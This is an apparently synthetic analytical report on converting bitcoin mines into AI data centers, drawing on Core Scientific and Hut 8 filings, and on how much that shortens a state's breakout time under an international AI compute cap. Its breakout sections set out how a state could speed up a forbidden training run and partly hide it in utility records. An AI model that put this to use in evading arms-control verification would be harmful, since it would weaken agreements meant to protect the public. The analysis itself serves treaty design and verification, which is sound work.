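# Cryptocurrency mining sites converted into AI data centers, and the power they offer a state in breakout

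## Background: bitcoin mines, AI data centers and breakout time

A bitcoin mine is an industrial site full of computers that use electricity to earn bitcoin by repeating one calculation. Like a mine, an AI data center uses a very large amount of power, but its chips, cooling and buildings have little in common with a mine's. Some of the bigger mining companies began to host AI machines around 2020, and the shift sped up after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories* (Smolaks, 2025), written for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers.

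The shift also matters for arms control, because several groups have proposed an international limit on the scale of AI training. A state that broke such a limit would need somewhere to run its chips, and mines already have large, working grid connections.

### What a mine does, and what carries over

Bitcoin's public ledger grows by one block of transactions about every ten minutes. To add a block, a miner feeds the block's contents and a guessed number into a hash function, a formula whose output looks random, and checks whether the result falls below a target. It almost never does, so the machine changes the number and tries again, trillions of times a second. The first miner to succeed publishes the block and collects new bitcoin plus fees. The network adjusts the target to keep the ten-minute pace, so if every miner buys faster machines, the miners together earn no more bitcoin. A miner's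 profit depends on its share of the world's guesses and on what it pays for electricity.

Electricity makes up almost all of a mine's running costs, according to Smolaks. Core Scientific, a Texas company that was one of the large American miners and is now becoming a landlord for AI firms, paid an average of $0.04 per kilowatt-hour across its fleet in 2024, according to figures in AllMind's *CORZ Q4 2024 Earnings Call*. At that price, a mine drawing 100 megawatts (MW) continuously spends about $35 million a year on power, and each extra cent per kilowatt-hour would add nearly $9 million. Miners therefore built where power was cheap and plentiful, and didn't pay to be near customers and network hubs as other data centers do. Some also accept *interruptible power*, which the grid operator may cut, or pay the customer to give up, during shortages. Miners can tolerate this because they lose little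 more during an outage than the coins they would have mined in that time.

The machines in a bitcoin mine are *mining ASICs* (application-specific integrated circuits), chips that compute only bitcoin's hash function. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a mining ASIC has neither the circuits for the multiplication nor the memory to hold a model. Software cannot make up for the missing hardware, so a state that seized bitcoin mines would gain no chips for AI training.

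The rest of the building is not much help either. Smolaks describes sites without ordinary server racks, batteries or generators, where the machines sometimes stand outdoors under a rain cover. Current AI racks draw 130 kilowatts or more each and need *direct-to-chip liquid cooling*, in which pipes carry liquid to plates on the chips. Most of the equipment between the substation and the computers therefore has to be removed, which leaves industrial land and access to power as the lasting assets.

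### Which megawatts?

Mining companies describe their sites in megawatts, but the number depends on which power they count. *Gross power* is what the whole site may draw from the grid, including cooling and losses. *IT power*, which companies also call critical or leasable power, is what reaches the computers. At Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, an approval for 100 MW added 70 MW of IT power, according to MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*; cooling and losses account for the other 30 MW. The ratio of gross to IT power there is about 1.4. The research institute Epoch AI also uses 1.4 as its default for data centers outside the biggest cloud companies, and 1.2 for those companies' data centers, according to its *Methodology*. Core Scientific expects a higher ratio of 1.5 at a site it agreed to buy in Hunt County, Texas, with about 430 MW gross and 285 MW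 leasable.

A site is *energized* once it can draw power, whether or not anyone has installed working AI chips. It is *billable* once the owner has handed it over and the tenant is paying. Energized capacity can be much larger than billable capacity. In March 2026, Core Scientific had energized about 350 MW for its main tenant and was billing for nearly 200 MW, according to MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Management said it would report the billing figure from then on.

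For a state in breakout, the most useful measure of a site is its *ready-powered capacity*, the power it can draw now without a new substation, transmission line or power plant. Companies seldom publish this figure. A mine in full operation has such capacity by definition. When Core Scientific announced its Hunt County site, the site had an approved schedule for connecting to the Texas grid, which is valuable to a developer but does not provide power immediately.

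AI chips differ widely, so their computing capacity is usually measured in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI adds up the peak rate at which a group of chips can perform 8-bit operations and divides by 1.979 × 10^15 per second, the rate of a single H100. By this measure, the chips sold worldwide had passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The unit measures only arithmetic, so two clusters with the same score may differ in memory and networking, which also matter in training.

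An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to get the demand of the whole facility. At 1.75 kilowatts per chip, Denton's 100 MW would power over 50,000 H100s. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the same supply would power more H100-equivalents.

### Three things called conversion

News stories use "conversion" for three different kinds of project. In a *hall retrofit*, the company keeps the mining building and replaces the machines, cooling and wiring inside it. In a *rebuild on site*, it puts up a new AI building on the mining campus and powers it through the mine's grid connection. A *new campus* is an AI site that a mining company develops on land where no mine was running.

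The differences matter a great deal for how quickly a state could find power, though they may not matter much to an investor, since all three end in a lease. A hall retrofit reuses the power and the shell. A rebuild on site reuses only the power. A new campus reuses neither and has to wait for its grid connection like any other data center; the mining company brings only its staff, its money and its habit of moving fast. Adding the three together therefore overstates the power that mines have ready, and averaging their construction times gives a figure that isn't accurate for any of them.

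Company totals often mix existing sites with new ones. Rallies' *Core Scientific Energizes 350MW, Secures 590MW CoreWeave Build for Early 2027 Completion* describes a program of about 590 MW for Core Scientific's main tenant that combines expansions at existing sites in Denton and Marble with entirely new campuses in Muskogee and Georgia. This classification may be wrong, because the source is a short investor summary and weak evidence of a site's history.

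Even a single campus can be hard to classify. Applied Digital, a mining operator in North Dakota, announced a 250 MW AI campus at Ellendale, where it already had a site. Smolaks notes that the company was still running more than 100 MW of mining at the time. New halls beside a mine need their own power supply to the extent that the mining machines keep running, even though the project looks like a rebuild on site.

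### Why miners turned to AI

The reward for mining a block of bitcoin halves every 210,000 blocks, or roughly every four years. In April 2024 it fell from 6.25 to 3.125 bitcoin, so the same machines, using the same electricity, earned half as many new coins. Core Scientific's revenue in the last quarter of that year was a third lower than a year earlier, which the company blamed on the halving and its decision to switch off mining machines to make room for AI.

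Core Scientific's mining revenue fell even when the bitcoin price rose. In the third quarter of 2025 the average price was 88% higher than a year before, but the company mined 55% fewer coins and its revenue from them fell from $68.1 million to $57.4 million. By the first quarter of 2026 that revenue was down to $30.1 million, from $67.2 million a year earlier, while Core Scientific reported that income from housing other firms' computers had risen from $8.6 million to $77.5 million. The drop in mining revenue reflects the company's move out of mining as well as the poor state of the business, because a company that unplugs its miners to free the power will mine less whatever the market does.

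The money on offer from AI companies was at least as strong a reason to convert as the state of the mining business. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips and itself began in crypto mining, signed 12-year agreements with Core Scientific for 500 MW. They are worth up to $8.7 billion, or about $725 million a year, more than three times Core Scientific's annual revenue from its own mining at the late-2025 rate. In July 2026 Core Scientific (2026) announced 15-year agreements with the chip designer AMD for about 530 MW more, with potential revenue of more than $14 billion, or roughly $1.8 million per megawatt per year. These sums depend on Core Scientific delivering the buildings. Still, a tenant committed for more than a decade should provide more predictable income than the bitcoin market, and lenders can be expected to take that into account.

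### Breakout time under a compute cap

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, so that other governments could react if it tried to build one. *AI breakout time*, a forum post of September 2026, applies the idea to AI and recommends a margin of two to three years, largely because estimates of AI progress are so poor that a planned three years might turn out to be one. The post defines breakout time as the time until a state reaches dangerous capabilities. Under a *compute cap*, an agreed upper limit on the computation used to train a model, it can be defined more narrowly and measurably as the time from a state's decision to break the cap to its completion of a forbidden training run.

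Breakout time is roughly how long other governments have to notice and respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rivals during which both keep adding computing capacity. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch the halted leader if it cheats at the start of the pause, but under six months if it waits two years, because it then has far more capacity to cheat with. The numbers come from an invented scenario and are not estimates. The mechanism is plausible, though the paper counts chips, data centers and electricity together as "compute". They need to be counted separately to assess mines, which become relevant when a state has chips but lacks powered sites to run them.

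*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving such an agreement, because the fastest frontier data center to date took around four months to build (the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale is 12 months). If a state could build one faster by converting a bitcoin mine, four months' notice would be too short.

How much power a breakout needs depends heavily on where the cap is set, and proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a strict limit in *FLOP*, or single arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest, 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10^25, and Aguirre proposes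 10^27, as do Miotti and colleagues.

Ten thousand H100s running at half their peak speed would draw less than 20 MW. They would pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day and 10^25 in twelve days, but would need more than three years to reach 10^27. At the low end of this range, power would hardly limit a state that only wanted to exceed the cap. Scher and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, already took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and no government would wreck a treaty for a model no better than that. A state that broke out would probably aim well past the cap, where power begins to matter.

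Mines matter only for some chips, however. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, states would gather their AI chips in monitored sites and could keep no more than 16 H100-equivalents together anywhere else. Chips in a working data center already have power, so a state that expelled the inspectors and kept running the chips there would not need a mine. It would need a site such as a mine for chips without a working data center: those in storage, those fresh from the factory, and those it has moved because its rivals know the old location and might attack it.

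A mine might also help to hide them in utility records. Investigators search these records for AI sites by looking for heavy, constant demand, and Koopmanschap and Barten observe that mines show the same pattern. The new cooling equipment would be harder to hide, since Epoch AI identifies AI data centers in satellite images partly by the rows of cooling units around them.

Before the state can train a model, it needs a building, cooling and power for its chips, and a network to connect them. It can work on all of these at once, so the delay is roughly the time the slowest one takes. A mine supplies only the power, so it shortens breakout time if power is the slowest, and hardly at all otherwise.

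Power is often the bottleneck for commercial projects. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that time to power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives, and attributes the delays to permits and queues for grid connections. A state in breakout could bypass much of that. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a national project in the United States that uses emergency law to prioritize its orders and requisition electricity from nearby plants. It concludes that power would not be a bottleneck compared with chips for a while. Two projects under way, at Abilene in Texas and Homer City in Pennsylvania, already plan large power supplies of their own. Raising the supply to 7.4 gigawatts would take only about 2% of Texas's generating capacity for Abilene, or 6% of Pennsylvania's for Homer City.

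The two findings are compatible, because Carnegie describes developers who must wait their turn and Epoch AI describes a government that need not. But a share of generating capacity shows only whether the electricity exists. A government can requisition a power plant by decree, but it still needs someone to make and install the transformers and lines that carry power to the chips. A working mine already has them. How much the mines are worth to a state in breakout depends on whether it would be waiting for this equipment, or would already have power at the site and be waiting for cooling and finished halls.

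## What a mine already has and what must be rebuilt

A transmission line brings electricity to a large mine at roughly 100,000 volts or more, and an AI chip uses it at about one volt. The equipment in between lowers the voltage in stages. A conversion can generally keep the stages nearest the grid but has to replace those nearest the machines. Engineering analysis can establish which stages need replacing, because that depends on equipment ratings and physics. It is a poor guide to how fast a builder will do the work, and dated records from actual sites are better evidence of that.

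Bajarin (2025), in *From Bitcoin to AI*, compared mining sites and AI data centers component by component and found little in the mining warehouse worth keeping. Press accounts can make conversion sound simpler. Fortune's *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific gives an AI roadmap* (2025) presented it as putting AI servers in the miners' warehouses. Bajarin, a technology analyst, gives no sources for most of his figures, so they are accurate to the nearest year or the nearest few million dollars at best.

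### From the transmission line to the rack

The mine's high-voltage line can stay, because an AI hall that draws 100 MW needs no heavier line than a mine that draws 100 MW. Operators of commercial AI sites want spare lines and transformers, though, so that a single fault does not stop the computers, and Bajarin notes that mines often have only one or two lines and a few main transformers. An owner with spare land and grid capacity can add a transformer fairly easily, but another high-voltage line can take years of permits and construction, even if the owner is willing to pay for it.

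The substation's main transformers lower the supply to medium voltage, commonly 10,000 to 35,000 volts, and its circuit breakers isolate faults. This equipment can stay too. A transformer serves any load up to its rating, so it suits an AI hall as long as the whole site, including cooling, draws no more power than the mine did. Relying on a single main transformer is risky because a replacement can take two to three years to arrive, but a state that needed the site for only half a year might well accept that risk.

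Medium-voltage cables then carry the power across the site. A mine may spread its load over a row of sheds, whereas an AI hall can draw the same power in one place, so a builder can reuse only the cables that already run to the hall and must lay any others it needs. According to Bajarin, the switchgear, the cabinets of breakers and switches that divide and protect the supply, also needs an upgrade.

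The equipment that must be replaced starts with the smaller transformers beside each building, which bring the supply down to the voltage the machines use. Mines run at 208 to 240 volts, while dense AI racks run at 480 volts or more because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. On an ordinary three-phase supply, a 130-kilowatt rack draws about 360 amperes at 208 volts but only 156 at 480. The heat lost in a cable rises with the square of the current, so the same cable would waste more than five times as much power at the lower voltage. A transformer's windings fix the ratio between its input and output voltages, so a crew cannot adjust a mine's units to deliver 480 volts.

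For the newest, dense AI racks, nothing downstream of a mine's medium-voltage cables is of much use, including the open shelves that hold the mining machines. A state that owned air-cooled AI servers could keep more of the wiring, because many of them have power supplies that accept 200 to 240 volts. The mining company IREN has run graphics chips in mining halls.

### Cooling and rack density

Nearly all the electricity that a chip draws turns into heat. A typical mine removes this heat with fans, which work at about 10 kilowatts per rack. Current AI racks often draw 120 to 180 kilowatts, and Bajarin says that liquid cooling becomes mandatory above roughly 30 to 40 kilowatts. Basic physics supports him, since removing 130 kilowatts from one rack with a coolant that warms by 10°C takes about 11 cubic meters of air per second, or about three liters of water per second.

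In a direct-to-chip system, the warmed liquid flows to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers that transfers the heat to a separate water circuit. That circuit runs outdoors to chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, or, where the weather is cool enough, to fan-cooled radiators. Almost no mine has any of this equipment. Bajarin judges that fitting it into a mine's existing building is often nearly as expensive and complicated as building from scratch.

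A mine has more than enough floor space for AI computers. A 100 MW mine at 10 kilowatts per rack fills 10,000 racks, while 65 MW of AI computers at 130 kilowatts per rack fit into 500. A state with air-cooled servers could use the spare room to spread them across more racks. At 30 to 40 kilowatts per rack, 65 MW would need about 1,600 to 2,200 racks, which fans could still cool, though the network cables would be longer. Servers built for liquid cooling would still need it even if they were spread out.

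The cooling a state must build therefore depends on which chips it owns, and the newest chips need the most cooling. Applied Digital designed its first AI hall at Ellendale for racks of 300 kilowatts and more. Smolaks reports that Nvidia intends to ship racks that draw over 500 kilowatts by the end of 2027, and doubts that many halls now under construction will be able to take them. A cooling plant that a state prepared in advance might not suit the chips it had when it broke out.

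### The building, the network and the site

AI racks are heavier than mining racks, and the pipes, cable trays and power bars above them add to the load. Bajarin notes that many mining warehouses have light frames that would need reinforcement. A builder could stand the racks on a ground-level concrete slab and hang the pipes from separate frames, so weight alone shouldn't rule out a retrofit. Dust may be a harder problem. Mining machines tolerate a stream of outside air, but dirt on the end of an optical fiber can block its signal, so an AI hall needs sealed walls and filtered air even if liquid carries away most of the heat.

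Core Scientific's correction to its accounts is some of the best evidence on how much of a mine survives, because a company has no reason to exaggerate a loss of this kind. In its *Form 10-Q/A*, the company corrected its error of keeping mining assets on its books at full value after committing to demolish them. The error had overstated its property, plant and equipment by about $127.3 million at the end of March 2025, roughly a fifth of the reported total. In April 2026, Core Scientific was building a new AI hall with precast concrete walls at its campus in Pecos, Texas, where mining still used 300 MW.

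Mines also have only modest networks, because each machine works alone. The chips in a training cluster need very fast links to exchange results constantly, but a state can install the switches and cables along with the chips. An outside connection is harder to add at a remote site, and Bajarin argues that a lack of fiber can make a mine effectively unusable for large AI clusters. That is plausible for a business that serves customers over the network, but training at one site needs much less bandwidth to the outside. For example, 60 terabytes of training text would arrive in under six days over a 1-gigabit-per-second line, and a truck could bring it on disks sooner.

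A converted mine needs more security because its contents are more valuable. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* (2026) puts the capital cost of Core Scientific's former mine at Marble, North Carolina, at $2.5 billion, which must include the chips. A mine of the same size might have cost tens of millions of dollars to build. A private owner has to pay for guards and access controls, but a state can post soldiers.

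### Lead times and costs

By Bajarin's figures, large substation transformers take two to three years to deliver, and medium-voltage transformers and switchgear take one to two. In important markets, getting from the first grid study to a working connection can take four years or more. Wayne Highfield, director of operations at the Indiana mining company Megawatt, likewise said that new substations and transmission lines "can take years", in an article reposted by the real-estate site CARNM. He has an interest in the claim, since he was arguing that developers should team up with miners.

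If these figures are right, converting a mine avoids the longest wait but not the second longest. A developer who would have needed four years for a new site could still wait one to two years for switchgear and the smaller transformers. Marble fits that range, with just under two years between Core Scientific's announcement in June 2024 and the full handover in May 2026, but one site's total time is not enough to identify which item caused the delay.

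Ordering equipment early can shorten a conversion. Parameter reports that Core Scientific now buys equipment with long delivery times in advance, and that critical hardware had already reached its 30 MW site in Auburn, Alabama, before the first phase opened. If a state quietly stocked switchgear and cooling equipment before it decided to break a compute cap, the delivery times wouldn't add to its breakout time. It could also seize equipment meant for other projects, which a commercial developer can't do. For a well-prepared government, the one to two years is therefore closer to an upper bound than to a forecast.

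Money is less of an obstacle. Bajarin puts an air-cooled mine at a few hundred thousand dollars per megawatt and a liquid-cooled AI site at $6 million to $8 million, or $10 million to $13 million for a Tier 3 site, where staff can service any component without shutting down the computers. He calls the gap between mines and AI sites roughly tenfold, but by his figures it is nearer twentyfold or more. The mining company Bitfarms signed a $128 million agreement when it set out to convert an 18 MW mine in Washington state. If that sum covers the building and its equipment, it comes to $7.1 million per megawatt, near the middle of Bajarin's $6 million to $8 million range.

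Company figures can look much lower because they leave out part of the cost. Core Scientific's *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2024 Earnings Presentation* (2025) gives $1.5 million per megawatt of IT power for its part of an expansion at Denton, which covers only the "powered core and shell", a building with electricity brought to it. Under the earlier contracts, CoreWeave advanced up to $1.5 million per megawatt and bought further items directly. For a state that already owns its chips, even the full price of a hall is less than the chips cost. At $6 million to $8 million per megawatt, 65 MW would cost $390 million to $520 million, about a fifth of Epoch AI's total for Marble.

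### How much gross power reaches the computers

A mine that cools with fans can use most of its gross power for computing. An AI site on the same connection can use only about two-thirds, judging by Core Scientific's plans.

| Site or program | Gross power (MW) | IT power (MW) | Gross ÷ IT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble, as planned in 2024 | 100 | 70 | 1.43 | Epoch AI |
| Marble, as delivered in 2026 | 103 | 65 | 1.58 | Core Scientific; Epoch AI |
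| All CoreWeave sites, as planned in early 2025 | 800 | 590 | 1.36 | Core Scientific |
| Austin, Texas | 20 | 18 | 1.11 | Core Scientific |
| Pecos, full plan of 2026 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1.50 | Core Scientific |

The company's estimates seem to have become more cautious. Its plans from 2024 and early 2025 mostly imply about 1.4 MW of gross power per MW of IT power, and the plans it announced in 2026, for Pecos and Hunt County, imply 1.5. At the ratio delivered at Marble, the 800 MW for CoreWeave would yield about 505 MW of IT power instead of 590. But Marble is only one site, and its gross figure may include power that the AI halls don't use, so 1.5 is a reasonable working value for a converted mine. At that ratio, 100 MW of mining power becomes about 67 MW for AI computers.

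Core Scientific's published plans do not break down the difference, but a rough budget for Marble accounts for most of it. If the chillers move four units of heat per unit of electricity on a hot day, removing the heat from 65 MW of computers takes about 16 MW. Pumps, fans and lighting might use another 5 MW, and losses in transformers and batteries 4 or 5 MW more. Including the computers, the total is about 91 MW. That leaves about 12 MW of the original 103 MW in reserve for extreme weather and for circuits that the designers could not load evenly. These are assumed round numbers, and the real proportions will vary with the climate.

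A state in a hurry could recover some of this power. In cold weather, or with chips that tolerate warm coolant, outdoor radiators could replace the chillers and free much of their 16 MW. The state could also keep a smaller reserve. Either change would help only if the hall had enough wiring and racks to use the extra power.

Only 300 MW of the 1,500 MW planned at Pecos was ready-powered capacity when Core Scientific announced the expansion, and the mine was already using it. The utility had contracted to supply another 300 MW. The remaining 900 MW would presumably come from the "behind-the-meter" supply in the company's plan, meaning power that reaches the site without passing through the utility's meter, usually from a plant on or beside it. At a ratio of 1.5, the mine's 300 MW would support 200 MW of AI computers, which matches the capacity that Parameter reports for the conversion of the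 existing mine.

### What tenants demand and what training needs

Commercial tenants expect the site to be available 99.98% to 99.995% of the time, according to Bajarin, which allows 26 to 105 minutes of downtime a year. Owners who fall short face penalties or lose the contract. To meet the target, they duplicate the power and cooling paths and install generators with 1.2 to 2 times the capacity of the IT load. Batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) power the computers until the generators start.

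Mines usually have no backup power or cooling. At Ellendale, according to Smolaks, Applied Digital planned two utility feeds, two spare units for most kinds of cooling equipment, and a tank system holding 1.36 million liters of chilled water. If the water is allowed to warm by 10°C, it can absorb the heat of a 100 MW hall for about nine and a half minutes. After a power failure, it provides cooling until the chillers restart, while batteries keep the chips running.

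Fred Thiel, chief executive of the large miner MARA, has voiced doubt in WIRED that mines can host such tenants. MARA itself has moved slowly. Coinspeaker's *MARA Holdings Posts $252M Q3 Revenue, Shifts to AI Infrastructure* (2025) reports that MARA installed its first ten AI racks at Granbury, Texas, to run finished models. A year later, MARA had about 1.9 gigawatts of energized capacity and was still negotiating with prospective tenants. According to International Business Times' *MARA Stock Jumps 13% After Bitcoin Miner Unveils $500 Million Buyback*, it hoped to sign two leases by the end of 2026 but warned they could slip into 2027.

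The doubt was too strong as a general rule, since CoreWeave has taken over all 65 MW at Marble, but it is fairer as a warning about unaltered mines. MARA itself now wants to lease out its power and land. Some of the resistance is organizational. Large cloud companies build from standard templates, and Bajarin argues that getting several departments to approve an unusual building can be a bigger obstacle than the engineering. A government that owned both the chips and the mine would not have this problem.

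Training still requires steady voltage, working cooling and a fast internal network. It also puts an unusual strain on the power supply, because thousands of chips can pause together to exchange results and then resume, swinging the site's demand by megawatts within seconds. A site may need batteries or capacitors to smooth these swings even if it has no backup power for a blackout.

### Running without backup

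Bajarin warns that a single power fluctuation can crash a training run that has gone on for days and corrupt its results. Such a crash is plausible, but operators can avoid losing days of work because training software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model and the state of its training, and resumes from the last good copy after a failure. Large clusters need checkpoints even with steady power, because other faults are frequent. A cluster of 100,000 chips has dozens a day in its optical links, according to Bajarin.

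The cost of leaving out backup is easy to estimate. An outage destroys the work done since the last checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between checkpoints. The cluster then stands idle until the power returns and the staff have restarted it. If *r* is the number of outages per hour, *T* the hours between checkpoints, *d* the length of an outage and *b* the time to restart, the share of time lost is

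*r* × (*T*/2 + *d* + *b*).

Epoch AI estimates that Marble has 79,000 H100-equivalents. At half their peak speed, these chips would need about 148 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed caps. If a training run saved a checkpoint every hour, and each outage lasted one hour and required a slow, three-hour restart, each outage would delay the run by four and a half hours on average. One outage a week would then lengthen the run by about four days. One a day, which would require a very unreliable grid, would lengthen it by about five weeks.

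Waiting for backup equipment could easily take longer than that. Bajarin reports backlogs for generators and batteries, and Smolaks expects large AI campuses to strain the supply of generators and UPS systems. By Bajarin's rule, a site of Marble's size would need 78 to 130 MW of generators. A state that cared mainly about speed would do better to start without backup equipment and accept the interruptions. Most of the loss in this example comes from restarting the cluster, so practicing restarts would help more than saving checkpoints more often.

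Some backup would still be worth having. A small battery for the storage machines would protect a checkpoint if the power failed while it was being written, and keeping older copies gives further protection. Coolant pumps and control systems should also have their own backup supply, since the chips can overheat quickly if a fault stops the pumps while they keep running. In a full blackout the chips stop too, so they produce almost no more heat. The calculation leaves out any damage from repeated sudden shutdowns, which could make frequent outages more harmful than the lost hours alone.

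Long outages are the more serious danger at a site with a single transmission line. If a storm or an attack cut the line for a month, the run would stop until it was repaired. Generators would be a weak defense, because a site drawing 100 MW would burn roughly 600,000 liters of diesel a day. A second line would help more, but it is one of the slowest things to build.

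## What contracts and filings show about the power, with Hut 8 as the main case

Before anyone builds a transmission line to an AI site, a developer has to ask the utility for power, pay for a study and sign a contract. Publicly traded companies then report their progress to investors every quarter. These documents are good evidence of who has a right to power, how much and from what date, because shareholders can sue a company that misstates these details. They don't reliably show what has been built on the site.

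Hut 8 grew out of bitcoin mining, and by late 2026 it had leased 949 MW of IT power to AI tenants. None of that power was at a former mine, and Hut 8 had not yet delivered any of it.

### The stages of a megawatt

When a developer requests a certain number of megawatts, the power is first *under study*. The utility and the grid operator simulate the grid with the new load to find out which lines and transformers would overload. The power is *approved* when they agree to connect the site, often in steps and on condition that certain upgrades come first. It is *contracted* when the developer signs an interconnection agreement and puts up money for the equipment. The site can be *energized* only after crews have built and tested that equipment, and the power becomes *billable* only when a tenant takes over a finished hall.

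A lease can come at almost any point in this sequence. A mine may have power for years before an AI company leases it, if one ever does. Hut 8 leased out River Bend, its Louisiana campus, before it had a working substation. A lease is therefore evidence that somebody wants the power, which may still be years away.

The early stages of a project cost little. On Hut 8's second-quarter call, transcribed in Statementdog's *Hut 8 Corp (HUT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), chief executive Asher Genoot said speculators spend tens of thousands of dollars on a connection request and an option on some land, then try to sell the package to a developer. He estimated that about 70% of the projects Hut 8 is offered are a waste of time, and said such requests inflate utilities' demand forecasts beyond real development.

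Companies quote large figures because investors value them partly on the power they might lease one day. Genoot noted that at a site with a gas pipeline, he could claim as many megawatts of on-site generation as the gas would support. He said Hut 8 leaves such projects out of its total to avoid "bragawatt" numbers. Even so, the breakdown that Hut 8 (2026) published with its third-quarter results shows that most of the total is at an early stage.

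| Hut 8's stage | What the company has done | Gross power, September 30, 2026 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Under diligence | Identified an undeveloped site and begun talks with utilities and landowners | 3,300 |
| Under exclusivity | Secured the site and completed a study showing a viable path to power | 3,180 |
| Under development | Begun signing land or power agreements, designing the site and seeking customers | 49 |
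| Under construction | Signed a commercial agreement and started work | 1,330 |
| Total | | 7,859 |

The two earliest stages account for 82% of the total. Genoot described the pipeline as greenfield, meaning Hut 8 starts from undeveloped land. A state that needed power at once could therefore ignore these sites.

Capacity listed as "under construction" can also still be in design. The second phase of Beacon Point, Hut 8's campus in Texas, added 500 MW to that category when the tenant signed a lease. For the quarter, Hut 8 reported progress on this phase only in civil design.

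Hut 8's total also fell during 2025, from 12,300 MW at the end of 2024 (Hut 8, 2025) to about 10,800 MW three months later (Hut 8, 2025) and 8,500 MW at the end of the year (Hut 8, 2026). The last figure excludes another 1,000 MW that River Bend might gain if the utility can supply it. The company signed its first AI leases in the same period, so a rise or fall in the total is a poor guide to its progress.

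Hut 8 also changed its definition of "under exclusivity." In mid-2025, Hut 8 (2025) counted a site if the company had an agreement that kept the land and power from other buyers, or if the utility had offered it an interconnection agreement. The 2026 definition instead requires control of the site and a completed power study. The 2,600 MW under exclusivity in March 2025 and the 3,180 MW in September 2026 therefore measure different things.

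### River Bend and Beacon Point

In December 2025 Hut 8 announced a 15-year lease of 245 MW of IT power at River Bend to Fluidstack, a company that runs AI computing for others. The lease is worth about $7 billion, and Google backs the payments. Genoot said that Hut 8 was building the campus for the AI developer Anthropic. At Beacon Point, Hut 8 has a 1,000 MW grid connection and has leased all of that capacity to a single tenant under two 15-year contracts, each for 352 MW of IT power. Together the contracts are worth about $19.6 billion.

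No mine appears ever to have run at either site. Genoot told investors that neither campus was a converted mine. Beacon Point came closest, because Hut 8 first planned to mine bitcoin there when it was unsure that the location would suit AI companies. As demand grew, tenants became less particular about location, and Hut 8 leased them the power it had planned to use for mining. Genoot had a motive for saying that neither campus was a converted mine, since his management was trying to stop Hut 8 from being labeled a bitcoin miner in transition. But the construction work supports his account, because Hut 8 was still building the main substation at both campuses in the second half of 2026, and a large mine would already have had one.

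River Bend is further along. Crews began erecting structural steel for the building in early June 2026 and for the substation in mid-July. By the end of September they had finished the steel and foundations for all four data halls, and the substation had been energized for the first time. Equipment installation has since begun, according to Zacks Equity Research's *HUT Q3 Earnings Call Focuses on AI Expansion and Project Financing* (2026). Hut 8 expects to deliver the first hall in the second quarter of 2027, a target unchanged since its February results, judging by Quartr's *Hut 8 (HUT) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026).

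Power therefore reached the campus at least six months before the first hall is due. The initial connection may carry only part of the planned 330 MW, and the quick work on the substation is weak evidence of how long its transformers took to arrive, since Hut 8 must have ordered them well in advance. Still, a government that seized River Bend in October 2026 would have found some power there but nowhere to use it, and its bottleneck would have been cooling and finished halls.

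Beacon Point is a few months behind. In the third quarter of 2026, crews began work on the substation, foundations and underground utilities of the first phase. Hut 8 expects first power in early 2027, the first hall in the third quarter of that year, and the first hall of the second phase in the second quarter of 2028. If it keeps to this schedule, power will again arrive before the halls.

Lenders have found these plans credible. They bought $3.25 billion of notes for River Bend and $4.25 billion for the first phase of Beacon Point, and they can seek repayment only from the projects. The notes come to about $13.3 million per megawatt of IT power at River Bend and $12.1 million at Beacon Point, around the top of Bajarin's range for sites with full redundancy. The comparison is rough because the notes also fund reserves for debt payments and Hut 8 adds its own capital. In June 2026, most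 of the proceeds from the notes were still in restricted accounts, held to pay for construction.

Rent is a better test than a contract of whether a hall works, because it starts only on delivery. A contract proves a right to power and a promise to build, but companies can sign one long before the hall can run any chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Hut 8 earned $1.4 million from housing other firms' computers directly, while Core Scientific was billing for 485 MW, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). Hut 8's AI leases, with a contract value of $26.6 billion, had not yet brought in any rent.

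### What became of Hut 8's mines

The mines are still operating. In March 2025 Hut 8 launched American Bitcoin, a mining company formed with Eric Trump, and began running its machines for the new business. Hut 8 had 665 MW of mining capacity at the time (Hut 8, 2025). It still owns about 54% of American Bitcoin, and Genoot puts the infrastructure serving that company at about 700 MW. The table below combines Hut 8's May 2026 site list with its later announcements.

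| Site | Location | Gross power (MW) | Use and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Mountain | Texas | 280 | Mining; Hut 8 owns half |
| Vega | Texas | 205 | Mining |
| Medicine Hat | Alberta | 67 | Mining |
| Salt Creek | Texas | 63 | Mining |
| Drumheller | Alberta | 42 | Mining; restarted after a shutdown |
| Kelowna and two sites in Vancouver | British Columbia | 1.9 | Conventional data centers |
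| Beacon Point | Texas | 1,000 | AI; under construction |
| River Bend | Louisiana | 330 | AI; under construction |
| Unnamed site | Not given | 50 | Under development |
| Two sites from Poolin | West Texas | Up to 230 | Partly energized; purchase agreed |

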